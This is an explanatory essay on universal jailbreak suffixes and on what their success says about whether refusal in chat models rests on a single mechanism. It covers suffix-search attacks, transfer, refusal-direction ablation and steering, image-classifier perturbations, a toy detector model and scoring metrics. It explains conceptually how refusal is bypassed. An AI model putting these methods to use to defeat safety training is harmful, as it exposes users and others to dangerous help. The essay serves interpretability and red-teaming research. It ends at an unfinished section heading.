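# Using universal attacks to measure how localized a model's safety behavior is

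## What are refusal, universal attacks and localization?

Developers train chat models to decline some requests, such as those for help writing malware. This trained behavior is called *refusal*, and a *jailbreak* is an input that gets around it. Some jailbreaks work on only one request. A *universal attack* is a fixed input that an attacker can add to many different harmful requests and that makes the model comply with a large share of them.

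In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) used a computer search to make 1,200 candidate attacks on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Each was a short string of gibberish fitted to a single harmful request. They then tried the strings on 741 requests. Most strings worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%.

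If one string gets a model to comply with hundreds of unrelated requests it would otherwise refuse, refusal may depend on a single mechanism inside the model. The attack results are only indirect evidence of this, because they record which inputs worked and not what happened inside the model. Interpretability research, the study of the computations inside a model, provides another kind of evidence, because researchers can remove a candidate mechanism and check whether the model still refuses. Comparing the two kinds of evidence requires a fairly exact definition of "a single mechanism".

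### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of writing to predict the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word. The resulting base model has only a weak tendency to refuse requests. Refusal comes mostly from later training, and *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) lists the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies, some of which are refusals. In preference training, it learns from pairs of replies in which one is better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies and receives a reward score for each.

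*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) measures how training changes a model's *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which a judge (here another model) classifies the response as harmful help. On 420 harmful prompts, some plain and some disguised, the base version of Gemma 2 9B had a rate of 72%. Supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 31%, and a form of preference training reduced it to zero. Both methods also increased refusals on a set of harmless requests that merely sound alarming, from 0.4% in the base model to about a third in the trained versions.

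Teaching a model to refuse doesn't take much data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the fine-tuning examples, which was often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. This is consistent with refusal relying on a narrow mechanism but doesn't establish it, since a few examples might equally well draw on knowledge about harm that is already spread across the network.

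Refusal in this sense is a yes-or-no decision, and some developers have moved away from it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained o3 either to comply or to refuse, and then trained GPT-5 differently. GPT-5's reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can score higher than a flat refusal. Most interpretability work on refusal uses open models of the older kind, and it is far less clear whether a model with graded answers contains anything like a switch between complying and refusing.

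Safety refusals differ from two related things, refusals due to lack of knowledge and blocking by a separate filter. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of refusal on 213 matched sets of four prompts. It found that they share mechanisms early on and diverge in the later layers, so they are not fully separate inside the model. Filters operate outside the model. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, runs separate classifiers that monitor the model's inputs and outputs, and reports that the first generation of them cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. An attack on such a system has to beat both the filter and the model's own refusal, so its success or failure is weaker evidence about either one.

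### Inside the model

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each input token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. Each token position has a running vector, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. Its value at a given layer and position is an *activation*.

Each layer makes its additions with two kinds of component. *Attention heads* carry information from earlier positions to later ones, never the reverse. *MLPs* (multilayer perceptrons) work on each position separately, so one token can affect the processing of another only through attention.

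Before a chat model receives the user's message, software wraps it in a fixed template that marks who is speaking. The *template tokens* that matter here are those between the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reply. These tokens are the same for every request, but their activations differ because attention brings in information from the message. They are also the last tokens the model processes before it produces the first word of its reply.

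An activation with several thousand numbers is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a *direction* in that space is a particular pattern across all those numbers. To find one for refusal, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and averaged the activations of each group. The difference between the two averages is the *refusal direction*.

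Researchers can use this direction in two ways. In *activation steering*, they add the vector to the activations as the model runs, which moves them toward their typical values for a harmful request. When Arditi and colleagues did this to Gemma 7B and asked for three health benefits of yoga, the model refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. *Directional ablation* removes the part of every activation that lies along the direction and leaves the rest unchanged, much as a flat map omits altitude but keeps north–south and east–west position. Steering tests whether the direction is sufficient to cause refusal, and ablation tests whether it is necessary. Arditi and colleagues found that it was both in 13 open models, though later work has complicated that result.

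### Where universal attacks come from

People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, using role-play and invented scenarios. Automating this was hard because text is made of discrete units, so a program can't change a word slightly the way it can brighten a pixel slightly. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a search that worked reliably on models trained to refuse. It looks for an *adversarial suffix*, a short and usually unreadable string added after the request. The program tries many token substitutions and keeps those that make the reply more likely to open with a sentence agreeing to the request. It targets this opening rather than any particular harmful text because a model that starts by agreeing will often carry on.

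The search can optimize an input for one request, which produces a *prompt-specific attack*, or look for a single string that works on many requests. Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of them with Vicuna 7B and 84% with Llama 2 7B Chat, both open models. Suffixes optimized for individual requests had succeeded on only 56% with Llama 2. It would be surprising for a shared suffix to beat tailored ones if the model had a separate safeguard for each request.

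But this order doesn't always hold. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, a general version of the same attack succeeded 20% of the time on Llama 2 7B, and the prompt-specific version 34.5%, according to the paper by Arditi and colleagues. This comparison used different requests and a different judge, and such choices can change the rates a good deal.

An attack is universal if it works on many requests, however it was found. Ben-Tov's team fitted each of its strings to a single request, but some still turned out to be universal. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on four open models, and found that some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but succeeded on others.

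Universality across requests also differs from *transfer*, the success of an attack on a model other than the one it was made for. Zou's team optimized a suffix on a handful of open models and tried it on commercial ones with 388 requests. It worked on 47% of them with GPT-3.5 and on under 2% with Claude 2. Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's did on Llama. Transfer depends on what two models have in common. Zou and colleagues suspected, for instance, that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were vulnerable because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Success across requests is the relevant measurement for studying how one model organizes its refusal, and a suffix that works on every request in that model would be good evidence even if it failed on all other models.

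AI companies use "universal" more loosely. For Anthropic, a universal jailbreak is a consistent strategy that works across many queries, even if the input is reworded each time. Its 2026 draft scale for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks accordingly treats universality as part of breadth, the number of distinct offensive tasks a technique opens up. The draft also lists safety training as one of several layers of protection. Jailbreaks of this broader kind still turn up in leading models. The UK's AI Security Institute found one for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 within six hours of starting, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). A fixed string is a better measuring instrument, though, because it has to work through the same tokens on every request, whereas a strategy that an expert adapts to each request may defeat a different obstacle each time.

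### Three senses of "localized"

A behavior is *localized* if it depends on a small part of the model. Researchers have used "part" to mean at least three things.

Some researchers call a behavior localized when it depends on only a few dimensions of activation space. The extreme case is a single refusal direction, which is one dimension out of thousands. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes later work that revised this single-direction account. One group found families of directions that can each control refusal, and another separated a direction for recognizing harm from a direction for refusing.

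Others mean components of the model: attention heads, MLPs, neurons or individual weights. Nguyen and colleagues cite claims that refusal operates through about 50 attention heads in Llama models, and that a single neuron is enough to bypass it. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), a study that transplanted weights, places most of it in the MLPs, especially in layers 8 to 11. It is hard to tell whether a search has found a real part or an artifact of the method. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, propose three requirements. Changing the region should change safety behavior, it should leave other abilities intact, and different sets of harmful requests should lead to the same region. Existing methods did poorly on the last requirement. With ten sets of requests, the weights or neurons identified by all ten were in most cases 28%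 to 72% of those identified by at least one.

The remaining sense of localization concerns token positions. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, argue that models base the decision to refuse too heavily on information collected at the template tokens. Altering activations there made the model more likely to start complying than altering activations in the request did. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise reports strong signals of harmfulness at the tokens that introduce the assistant's turn, in model families from Llama to gpt-oss.

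A behavior can be localized in one of these senses but not the others. All layers write to the same residual stream, so fifty heads and a dozen MLPs could each add a little along one direction. Ablating that direction would cancel all their contributions, while deleting any single head would barely matter. Or one head could write a different pattern for every kind of harm, so that refusal occupied few components but many dimensions. A universal suffix can only supply tokens for later positions to attend to. It can't directly change heads or dimensions, so we can't immediately infer from its success in which of the three senses refusal is localized, if any.

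### Distributed and redundant

Refusal that isn't localized may be spread out in different ways. It may be *distributed*, with many parts of the model each handling some of the requests, as mail carriers each cover their own streets. If one part fails, the model stops refusing only the requests that part handled. Refusal may also be *redundant*, like a door with three locks that can each keep it shut. Several parts can then each produce the refusal alone, so disabling one of them doesn't stop the model from refusing.

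Ablation should distinguish distributed refusal from redundant refusal. If refusal is distributed, removing one part should make the model comply with some kinds of request while still refusing others. If it is redundant, the model's behavior should not visibly change until the last part is removed.

Real models don't fit either picture neatly. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) accept the evidence that several features take part in refusal, but ablating one direction sharply raised the attack success rate in the four models they tested. They call such a mechanism *fail-open* because the model complies when part of the mechanism fails. A *fail-closed* mechanism would keep refusing. Refusal might require every feature to work, or the features might overlap so much that removing one direction damages them all. The ablation doesn't show which explanation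 is right. In either case, the number of features that take part in refusal is a poor guide to how many an attacker has to disable.

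## Why would one attack that works everywhere point to one mechanism?

Researchers first inferred a shared mechanism from universal attacks on image classifiers, networks that give each picture a label such as "sea lion" or "table lamp". Pictures suit the argument better than text because an attacker can add exactly the same pattern of small pixel changes to every picture, and the size of that pattern can be measured and compared across attacks.

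### A single perturbation for most pictures

A picture with d pixel values is a point in a space with d dimensions. A change to the picture, or *perturbation*, is a vector added to that point. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) call a perturbation universal if its length is at most a chosen limit ξ and it changes the classifier's label for at least a fraction 1 − δ of natural pictures. The new label can be anything.

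They fitted perturbations to 10,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large labeled collection, and tested them on 50,000 others. Each perturbation's length was limited to 2,000, about 4% of the length of a typical picture. Across the six networks they attacked, a single perturbation changed the labels of 82 to 90% of the new pictures, though people could barely see the difference. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) also found universal perturbations for recent models that link pictures with text.

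An effective universal perturbation suggests a shared mechanism because of how perturbations move pictures toward the *decision boundary*, the surface in picture space where the label changes. The shortest route from a picture to the boundary meets it at a right angle, along a direction called the *normal*. If the boundary is fairly flat there, only the part of a perturbation that lies along the normal brings the picture closer to it. If the normals near different pictures pointed in unrelated directions, no fixed vector could line up with many of them, and the best universal perturbation would do little better than a random one.

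A random vector in d dimensions has only about 1/√d of its length along any given direction, so to fool a classifier it must be about √d times as long as the shortest perturbation that works. For most ImageNet images, that is a length of about 20,000. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found universal perturbations a tenth as long, so the normals to the decision boundary near different images must have a lot in common.

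They checked this on CaffeNet, one of the six networks. For each of many pictures, they computed the shortest perturbation that changed the label, scaled it to length 1, and made it a column of a matrix. If there were one flat boundary between two classes, every column would lie along the same line. The matrix's *singular values* measure how much of the collection lies along each of several perpendicular directions. They decline slowly when the columns are random, but CaffeNet's fell quickly, so a small number of directions accounted for most of the collection.

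If that is right, even a random vector should work well as long as it stays within those few directions. The team kept the leading 100 directions and drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the space they span. It changed the labels of nearly 38% of pictures not used in the calculation. A random vector of the same length from the full space changed 10%, and the universal perturbation found by search changed 85%.

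These results are evidence for a small shared subspace, which is a weaker claim than a single shared direction. A hundred dimensions is few compared with the roughly 150,000 of an ImageNet picture, but a subspace of that size can still contain many different attacks. Five runs of the search on another network, GoogLeNet, produced five universal perturbations that were nearly perpendicular to one another. Retraining a network on perturbed pictures also helped less than one would expect if there were only one direction to fix. After retraining, a newly computed perturbation still changed 76.2% of labels, down from 93.7%, and after a second round the figure was 80.0%.

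The sizes also suggest a case between completely unrelated normals and a single flat boundary. If a random perturbation needs a length of 20,000 in 150,000 dimensions, the shortest perturbation for an individual picture must be about 50 long. The universal perturbation, whose length was capped at 2,000, was therefore about 40 times as long. It would have been nearly 400 times as long if the normals were completely unrelated, and could have been the same length if a single flat boundary lay at the same distance from every picture. The 40 is only a rough upper estimate, because the team fixed the cap in advance and didn't look for the shortest universal perturbation.

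### Flat and curved boundaries

A follow-up paper, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017), turned the argument into a theorem. Suppose the boundary is roughly flat near each picture, the shortest perturbation that changes each picture's label has length 1, and the normals to the boundary lie almost entirely in a subspace of m dimensions. Then some vector with a length proportional to √m changes the label of most pictures, provided the attacker may choose for each picture whether to add or subtract it. The attacker needs this choice because moving every picture the same way across a flat boundary between two classes can only change the labels of pictures on one side. Random noise needs a length proportional to √d, where d is the number of input dimensions, so the vector is much shorter than the noise whenever m is much smaller than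 d.

This didn't fully explain the attacks. In deep networks m was larger than the number of classes, and the theorem's bound on the length of a universal perturbation was much longer than the perturbations that actually worked. The team found a better explanation in curvature. Someone who walks parallel to a straight wall never reaches it, but if the wall bends toward them, they will run into it. A decision boundary can also bend toward a picture along some direction, which the team calls *positive curvature*, and a step in that direction can cross the boundary even if it is at a right angle to the normal. If the same directions are positively curved for most pictures, a vector along them is universal. The team proved that when the curvature is at least κ across most of a shared subspace of m dimensions, a length of about 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ is enough, so more sharply curved boundaries allow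 smaller attacks.

They tested the idea on a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. They estimated the shared curved directions from 100 pictures, then drew random vectors from the subspace those directions span. At a fifth of the length that ordinary random noise would need, these vectors changed the network's labels for nearly 85% of new pictures. The original search did about as well but needed at least 2,000 pictures. Random vectors from the subspace of normals changed fewer labels.

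The shortest path across the boundary between refusal and compliance may differ from the path a universal attack takes. Both can be shared across inputs, so a universal attack could be good evidence of shared structure even if it moves the model in a direction other than the one that best separates refusal from compliance.

Newer measurements support part of the curvature account. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) examined boundary points near CIFAR-10 test pictures and found that more curved boundaries go with greater vulnerability. *Adversarial training*, which trains a network on attacked examples, made the boundaries flatter and moved them farther from the pictures. But in ordinarily trained networks the average curvature tended to be negative, so the boundary bent away from the picture on average. Every boundary point had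 some directions of positive curvature and some of negative, and the earlier explanation requires only a few positive ones, as long as many pictures share them. Paiton and colleagues built a separate subspace around each picture, so their averages don't show whether pictures share these directions.

According to Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, the network uses the shared directions to recognize classes. They found that a large enough step along one direction made the network classify almost any picture as a frog, while a step along another made it stop classifying frogs as frogs. The score for a class was roughly the sum of a term that depended on the picture's component along such a direction and a term that depended on everything else. Suppressing the network's response to these directions would therefore reduce its accuracy. This is about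 the best case for inferring one mechanism from a universal attack, because the attack works through a feature that the network relies on.

Such sharing isn't inevitable. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports that universal directions are easy to find in ordinary networks because perturbations tailored to single images cluster in a small subspace. In adversarially trained networks, however, it found no direction that the tailored perturbations shared.

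### Universal attacks without a shared mechanism

Universal attacks can also exist for other reasons. In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) studied attacks confined to any small subspace, with universal perturbations as the one-dimensional case. Under fairly general conditions, they proved a minimum success rate that depends on the *margin* and on how well the subspace lines up with the directions in which the classifier's output changes fastest. The margin is the output divided by its steepness, which roughly measures the distance to the decision boundary. A universal attack may therefore succeed because many inputs share a sensitive direction, or because they are all so close to the boundary that even a poorly aligned perturbation is enough.

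High dimensions alone can make universal attacks possible. Imagine a classifier that gives one label to every point inside a ball of radius 1 and another label to every point outside, with inputs spread evenly through the ball. Nearly all of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. In 1,000 dimensions, a bound derived by Dohmatob and colleagues implies that shifting every point by 0.2 in the same direction moves more than 99% of them outside. This holds for any direction, so universal attacks exist even though no direction in the ball is special. Dohmatob and colleagues extend the result to bounded regions of other shapes.

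Comparing a universal attack with random perturbations can distinguish the cases. In the ball, a random direction works as well as a carefully chosen one, whereas in CaffeNet random perturbations succeeded 10% of the time and the chosen one 85%. The existence of a universal attack is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism, but it is much better evidence when the attack far outperforms random ones of the same size.

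Another objection is that the attack may work by adding features of its own to the input. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this explanation with the geometric one. In the work it describes, the network's output followed the universal perturbation more closely than the picture, as if the picture were noise. Perturbations optimized to produce the label "sea lion" contained shapes that people could recognize as sea lions. Moosavi-Dezfooli's team had already noticed that their perturbations sent most pictures to a few labels, though they suspected this was because those labels occupied large regions of picture space.

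A suffix might work on a chat model in a similar way, by drowning out the harmful request without disabling any safeguard. It would then succeed on many requests even if each kind of harm had its own detector, because no detector would receive a strong enough signal. We can't use success rates to tell such a suffix from one that switches off a shared detector, since both would work on nearly every request.

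### A toy model of refusal

A toy model, made up for illustration, shows what we could learn from the sizes of attacks if refusal were simple.

Suppose a model contains one or more harm detectors. Each measures the activation along one direction, and the directions are perpendicular to one another. A detector reads 0 on harmless requests and 1 on any harmful request it responds to. The model refuses if any detector reads above 0. An attack adds a vector to the activation, and to succeed it must lower every active detector's reading by 1. The size of the attack is the length of the vector.

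If *one shared detector* responds to all harmful requests, the same shift of length 1 is enough for every request, so the prompt-specific and universal attacks both have size 1.

Now suppose there are 16 separate detectors, each for one category of harm. A malware request sets off only the malware detector, so a tailored attack still needs a length of 1. A universal attack has to lower all 16, because it must work whichever one is active. The detectors' directions are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem the universal attack needs a length of √16, or 4. This is the √m in the flat-boundary theorem, where m is the number of dimensions the normals span, here 16.

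Finally, suppose there are *16 redundant detectors* that all fire on every harmful request. Any one of them can trigger refusal, so even an attack on a single request must lower all 16. The prompt-specific and universal attacks both have size 4.

We can also ablate the *pooled mean difference* in each arrangement. This is the refusal direction computed from an equal number of requests from every category of harm. With one shared detector, the difference lies along that detector's direction, so ablating it removes the whole signal. The same happens with redundant detectors, because every harmful request makes all 16 detectors read 1. The difference points exactly along that pattern, and ablating it sets all 16 readings to zero at once.

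With separate detectors, each one fires on a sixteenth of the harmful requests, so after averaging, the mean difference has a value of only 1/16 on each detector. Ablating the mean difference lowers the malware detector's reading on a malware request from 1 to 15/16, and the model still refuses.

| Arrangement | Size of prompt-specific attack | Size of universal attack | Signal removed by pooled ablation |
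|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One shared detector | 1 | 1 | all |
| 16 separate detectors | 1 | 4 | 1/16 |
| 16 redundant detectors | 4 | 4 | all |

The ratio of the universal attack's size to the prompt-specific attack's size shows whether requests share detectors. It is 1 when they do and 4 when each category has its own. The prompt-specific size measures redundancy, since it rises from 1 to 4 only when all the detectors respond to the same request. The universal size alone can't distinguish separate detectors from redundant ones, because it is 4 in both cases.

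Pooled ablation reliably identifies separate detectors, but it can't distinguish one detector from many that fire together. When Arditi et al. removed a single direction, the models stopped refusing. That result rules out something like the 16 separate detectors, but 16 redundant detectors would have produced it too.

The outcome also depends on how the model combines its detectors. If it refused only when all 16 fired, lowering any one of them would prevent refusal. The prompt-specific and universal attacks would both have size 1 and ablation would remove all refusals, as with one shared detector. This is one of the possibilities that Coalson and Hong's fail-open result leaves open.

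### Which arrangement does training produce?

Some theory suggests that ordinary training tends to merge detectors that could have stayed separate. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies networks with one hidden layer trained to sort nearly perpendicular examples into two classes. A robust solution exists in which each example has its own neuron. In that solution, changing how the network classifies any example takes a perturbation on the order of √d, comparable to the distance between examples.

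Training doesn't find that solution. Vardi and colleagues proved that an idealized version of gradient descent, the standard training method, produces a network with a weakness shared by all its training examples. Subtracting a single vector from the examples in one class and adding it to those in the other changes the label the network gives to every example. The vector's length is on the order of √(d/m) for m examples, so it shrinks as the number of examples grows, up to the maximum number the proof allows. The vector is proportional to the sum of one class's examples minus the sum of the other's.

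*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to clustered data and to unseen test examples. The harmful vector depended only on the data distribution, so the same vector worked on any network trained this way. In this setting, the data and the training method are enough to explain both universality and transfer.

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained on k perpendicular clusters divided between two classes. Each neuron learns the average of all the clusters in its class. A perturbation on the order of √(d/k) defeats this network, while a network with a separate detector for each cluster would withstand perturbations up to the order of √d. Because all the neurons for a class learn the same averaged direction, the mechanism is localized in dimensions but spread over many components.

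This suggests a fourth arrangement for the toy model, in which each of the 16 categories of harm still writes a value of 1 along its own direction, but one detector reads the sum of all 16 values. An attacker can now cancel the 1 by lowering each value by 1/16, a shift of length 1/4 that works on every request. Pooled ablation still removes only 1/16 of the value that a malware request writes, but it also pushes the other 15 values below zero, so the sum is exactly zero and the model complies. A model could therefore represent 16 kinds of harm separately and still be easier to attack than one with a single plain detector, because the weakness is in how it reads the representations.

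In Li and colleagues' setting, a network that had to name the cluster and not just the class learned separate detectors and withstood much larger perturbations. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on all ten classes were likewise more robust on a two-way task than networks trained only on two merged classes. More detailed labels don't guarantee robustness, because the team also constructed a network that names every cluster correctly and remains fragile.

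Refusal training looks more like the version with two labels, since it mostly rewards a model for refusing, regardless of which kind of harm it has recognized. That makes merged detectors plausible in chat models, but the proofs apply to a setting very different from transformers. For instance, the feature-averaging theorem assumes that the number of dimensions is at least on the order of the tenth power of the number of clusters. The same pattern appeared in a simulation with 10 clusters and 3,072 dimensions, so that assumption may be stricter than necessary.

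### Where real models may break the assumptions

The toy detectors are linear, and each reads the same direction on every request. A real model might recognize harm along directions that change with the input. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) bases its theory of refusal on this possibility and assumes a separate sensitive subspace around each input instead of one for the whole model. If that is right, a vector that suppresses refusal on one request might do little on another, even if the same heads and MLPs handle both. The ratio of sizes would then be high, and a researcher relying on the toy model would wrongly conclude that separate components handle the two requests.

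The model also assumes that all margins are equal. Suppose all requests share one detector, but its readings are spread evenly between 1 and 4. A universal attack needs a length of 4 to cover the strongest reading, while the average prompt-specific attack needs only 2.5. The ratio is then 1.6, even though there is only one detector. Allowing the universal attack to miss a few requests would lower the ratio, so an attack's size is hard to interpret without its success rate. This also applies to separate detectors, where an attack that covers only half of the 16 categories has a length of √8, or about 2.8.

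Unknown margins are a bigger problem for measuring redundancy. A single detector that reads 4 on every harmful request gives sizes of 4 and 4 and loses everything to pooled ablation, just like 16 redundant detectors that each read 1. The absolute size indicates redundancy only if we already know how far one detector's reading has to fall, and we can't learn that about a real model from the attack alone. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to push the activation in directions other than the pooled one, or disable suspected detectors one at a time.

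Finally, an attacker in the toy model can move the activation anywhere, but someone writing a suffix can only choose tokens, and some shifts may be impossible to produce with any string. Text attacks also move activations in directions that wouldn't help in the toy model. In experiments by Ball and colleagues, the suffixes that worked on more requests pushed activations further against the refusal direction, but they also tended to shift them more at right angles to it. This sideways movement may be a by-product of using real tokens. It may also help the attack, as it does in image classifiers with curved decision boundaries. In that case, the distance moved along the refusal direction would understate how far the suffix had to move the activation.

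## How are the existence, size and ease of finding of universal attacks measured?

The toy model gave every attack an exact size and assumed that the attacker could find the smallest one. With a real chat model, researchers can only test the suffixes they have, measure how large a change each one makes, and record how much work it took to find. These measurements can conflict. For example, a model might have a very short universal suffix that almost no search finds.

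### Testing whether a universal suffix exists

To score a suffix, a researcher adds it unchanged to each of n harmful requests and has a judge mark each reply 1 if it gives harmful help and 0 if it doesn't. The suffix's *universality score* is the average of those marks:

U(s) = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n

Here s is the suffix and Jᵢ is the mark for request i. A universal attack exists if some suffix scores above a threshold that the researcher chooses. The best suffixes in Ben-Tov's collection would qualify at a threshold of 50%, but none would at 90%.

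The best score in a collection is only a lower bound on the highest possible score. One suffix that scores 90% proves that a universal attack exists, but even a thousand searches can miss a suffix that would work. Failure to find a universal suffix is therefore fairly poor evidence that refusal is distributed.

The full distribution of scores is more informative than the best score or the average. An average of 45% could come from suffixes that each work on about half the requests, or from a set where half the suffixes work on nearly every request and the rest on almost none. A wide spread also lets researchers look for what separates strong suffixes from weak ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues did this by sampling 350 suffixes with a wide range of scores and running them on 30 harmful instructions.

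Picking the best of many suffixes inflates its score. Suppose 1,200 suffixes each work on 10% of all possible requests, and a researcher tries them on the same 25. By luck alone, the best one will very probably succeed on at least 8 of the 25, a score of 32%. On new requests, its score will fall back to about 10%. Choosing the suffix on one set of requests and scoring it on another, as Zou's team did, avoids this inflation. Even then, a score of 84% on 100 new requests has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

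New requests can still resemble the old ones. If every request in both sets concerns malware, a high score shows only that the malware requests have something in common. A stricter test is to leave an entire category of harm out of the search and score the suffix on that category alone. This test best distinguishes one shared detector from the toy model's 16 separate ones.

### An invented example

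The table shows made-up results for four suffixes and five requests. A 1 means the model gave harmful help. In the last row, a separate search produced a tailored suffix for each request.

| | Malware 1 | Malware 2 | Weapons 1 | Weapons 2 | Fraud | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Suffix A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| Suffix B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Suffix C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 40% |
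| Suffix D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Tailored suffixes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 60% |

The average universality score is 45%. A researcher who tested only malware requests would have given A and B the same perfect score, although B fails on every other kind of request. B and C have equal scores but work on entirely different requests, so they may act on different parts of the model.

Another measure is the *smallest covering set*, the fewest suffixes that together work on every request. Here it is A and C, because A works on the first four requests and C works on the fraud request. A covering set of one would be consistent with a shared mechanism, while a model with a separate safeguard for each category might need one suffix per category. But the result depends on which suffixes the searches found. Without A, no combination would cover the second weapons request. Chance also matters a lot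 in a table this small. If each of the 20 pairs of suffix and request succeeded independently with a probability of 45%, the four suffixes would cover all five requests about 62% of the time.

The last comparison divides the best universal suffix's success rate by the success rate of suffixes tailored to each request. Here the rates are 80% and 60%, so the ratio is 1.33. A ratio above 1 means the tailored search missed suffixes that work, because a perfect search on a single request would find any universal suffix that works on it, or something as good. For example, the tailored search failed on the second malware request, where A, B and D all work. The ratio therefore partly measures how bad that search was. A and C together cover every request, so a perfect tailored search would score 100%, and the ratio would be 0.8.

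The same reasoning applies to Llama 2, where the success rates from Zou's team give a ratio of 1.5. If the two sets of requests were about equally hard, the tailored searches must have missed many suffixes that would have worked. The HarmBench figures give a ratio of only about 0.6 for the same model.

### Measuring size

A suffix's size can be measured by its length in tokens, but researchers often fix that length before they search, so it reflects their choice, as the cap on perturbation length did for pictures. To measure the model instead, they would have to repeat the search at several lengths and report the shortest suffix that reaches a given score. Token counts also mean little for a *soft suffix*, which is made of freely chosen vectors instead of real tokens, because a vector can take far more values than a token can.

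A second measure is the shift in activation space. The researcher picks a layer and a position, such as the last template token, and subtracts the activation without the suffix from the activation with it. The length of the difference depends on the scale of the model's activations, so it helps to divide it by the distance between the average harmful and average harmless activations. Suppose those averages are 10 units apart, and a suffix shifts the activation 8 units toward the harmless side along the refusal direction and 6 units at right angles to it. The total shift is 10 units, which equals the gap, but the suffix has closed only 80% of the gap. Because Ball and colleagues observed sideways movement, researchers should report both the total shift and the fraction of the gap closed.

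The third measure counts bits, and it comes from an experiment that had nothing to do with refusal. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, altered the activations of the first few tokens of a text to force a model to continue it with an exact sequence of the attacker's choice. The longest sequence that he could force followed a simple law:

t_max = κ f a / n

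Here a is the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controls, f is the fraction of each activation's dimensions the attacker may change, and n is the number of texts that the same change must steer at once, each to its own target. The constant κ, the *attack multiplier*, is the number of output tokens that can be controlled with one token's worth of activations. In a model with 70 million parameters, κ was about 24. An attacker who changed one token's activations could therefore control about 24 tokens after one text, or about 6 tokens after each of four texts.

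Larger models have longer activation vectors and a proportionally larger κ. To compare them, Fort defined *attack resistance* as the number of bits an attacker must control in the input to fix one bit of the output:

χ = d p / (κ log₂ V)

An activation with d dimensions stored at p bits each holds dp bits, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of V tokens takes log₂ V bits. The number of input bits an attacker needs to control one output bit, χ, stayed between about 16 and 25 across models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Attacks that replaced tokens were far weaker per token than attacks on activations. In the 70-million-parameter model, it took about eight replaced tokens to control one output token. Per input bit, however, the two kinds of attack were within a factor of two of each other in strength.

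The token figure of eight input bits per controlled output bit gives a rough estimate of how many refusals a suffix could reverse. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 312 bits, so it could control about 39 bits of output. If the model made a separate yes-or-no decision on each request, and each decision took one bit to control, the suffix could reverse about 39 of them. A suffix of that length that worked on several hundred requests would have to exploit something the requests share.

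This is only an analogy, because Fort's targets were arbitrary strings of text, whereas a chat model already complies most of the time. Testing the suffix on held-out requests supports the same conclusion with fewer assumptions. The search can't use bits on the details of requests it never tried, so if the suffix works on them, they must have something in common with the requests it did try.

Fort's own explanation is that models are vulnerable to these attacks because the attacker controls many more dimensions of input than the output has. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 numbers, while naming one of 1,000 classes takes only about 10 bits, and deciding whether to refuse takes one. On this view, we should expect small attacks to work on almost any model, however it organizes refusal. A small universal suffix is therefore weak evidence of localization unless prompt-specific attacks on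 the same model are about the same size.

### Measuring how easy the search is

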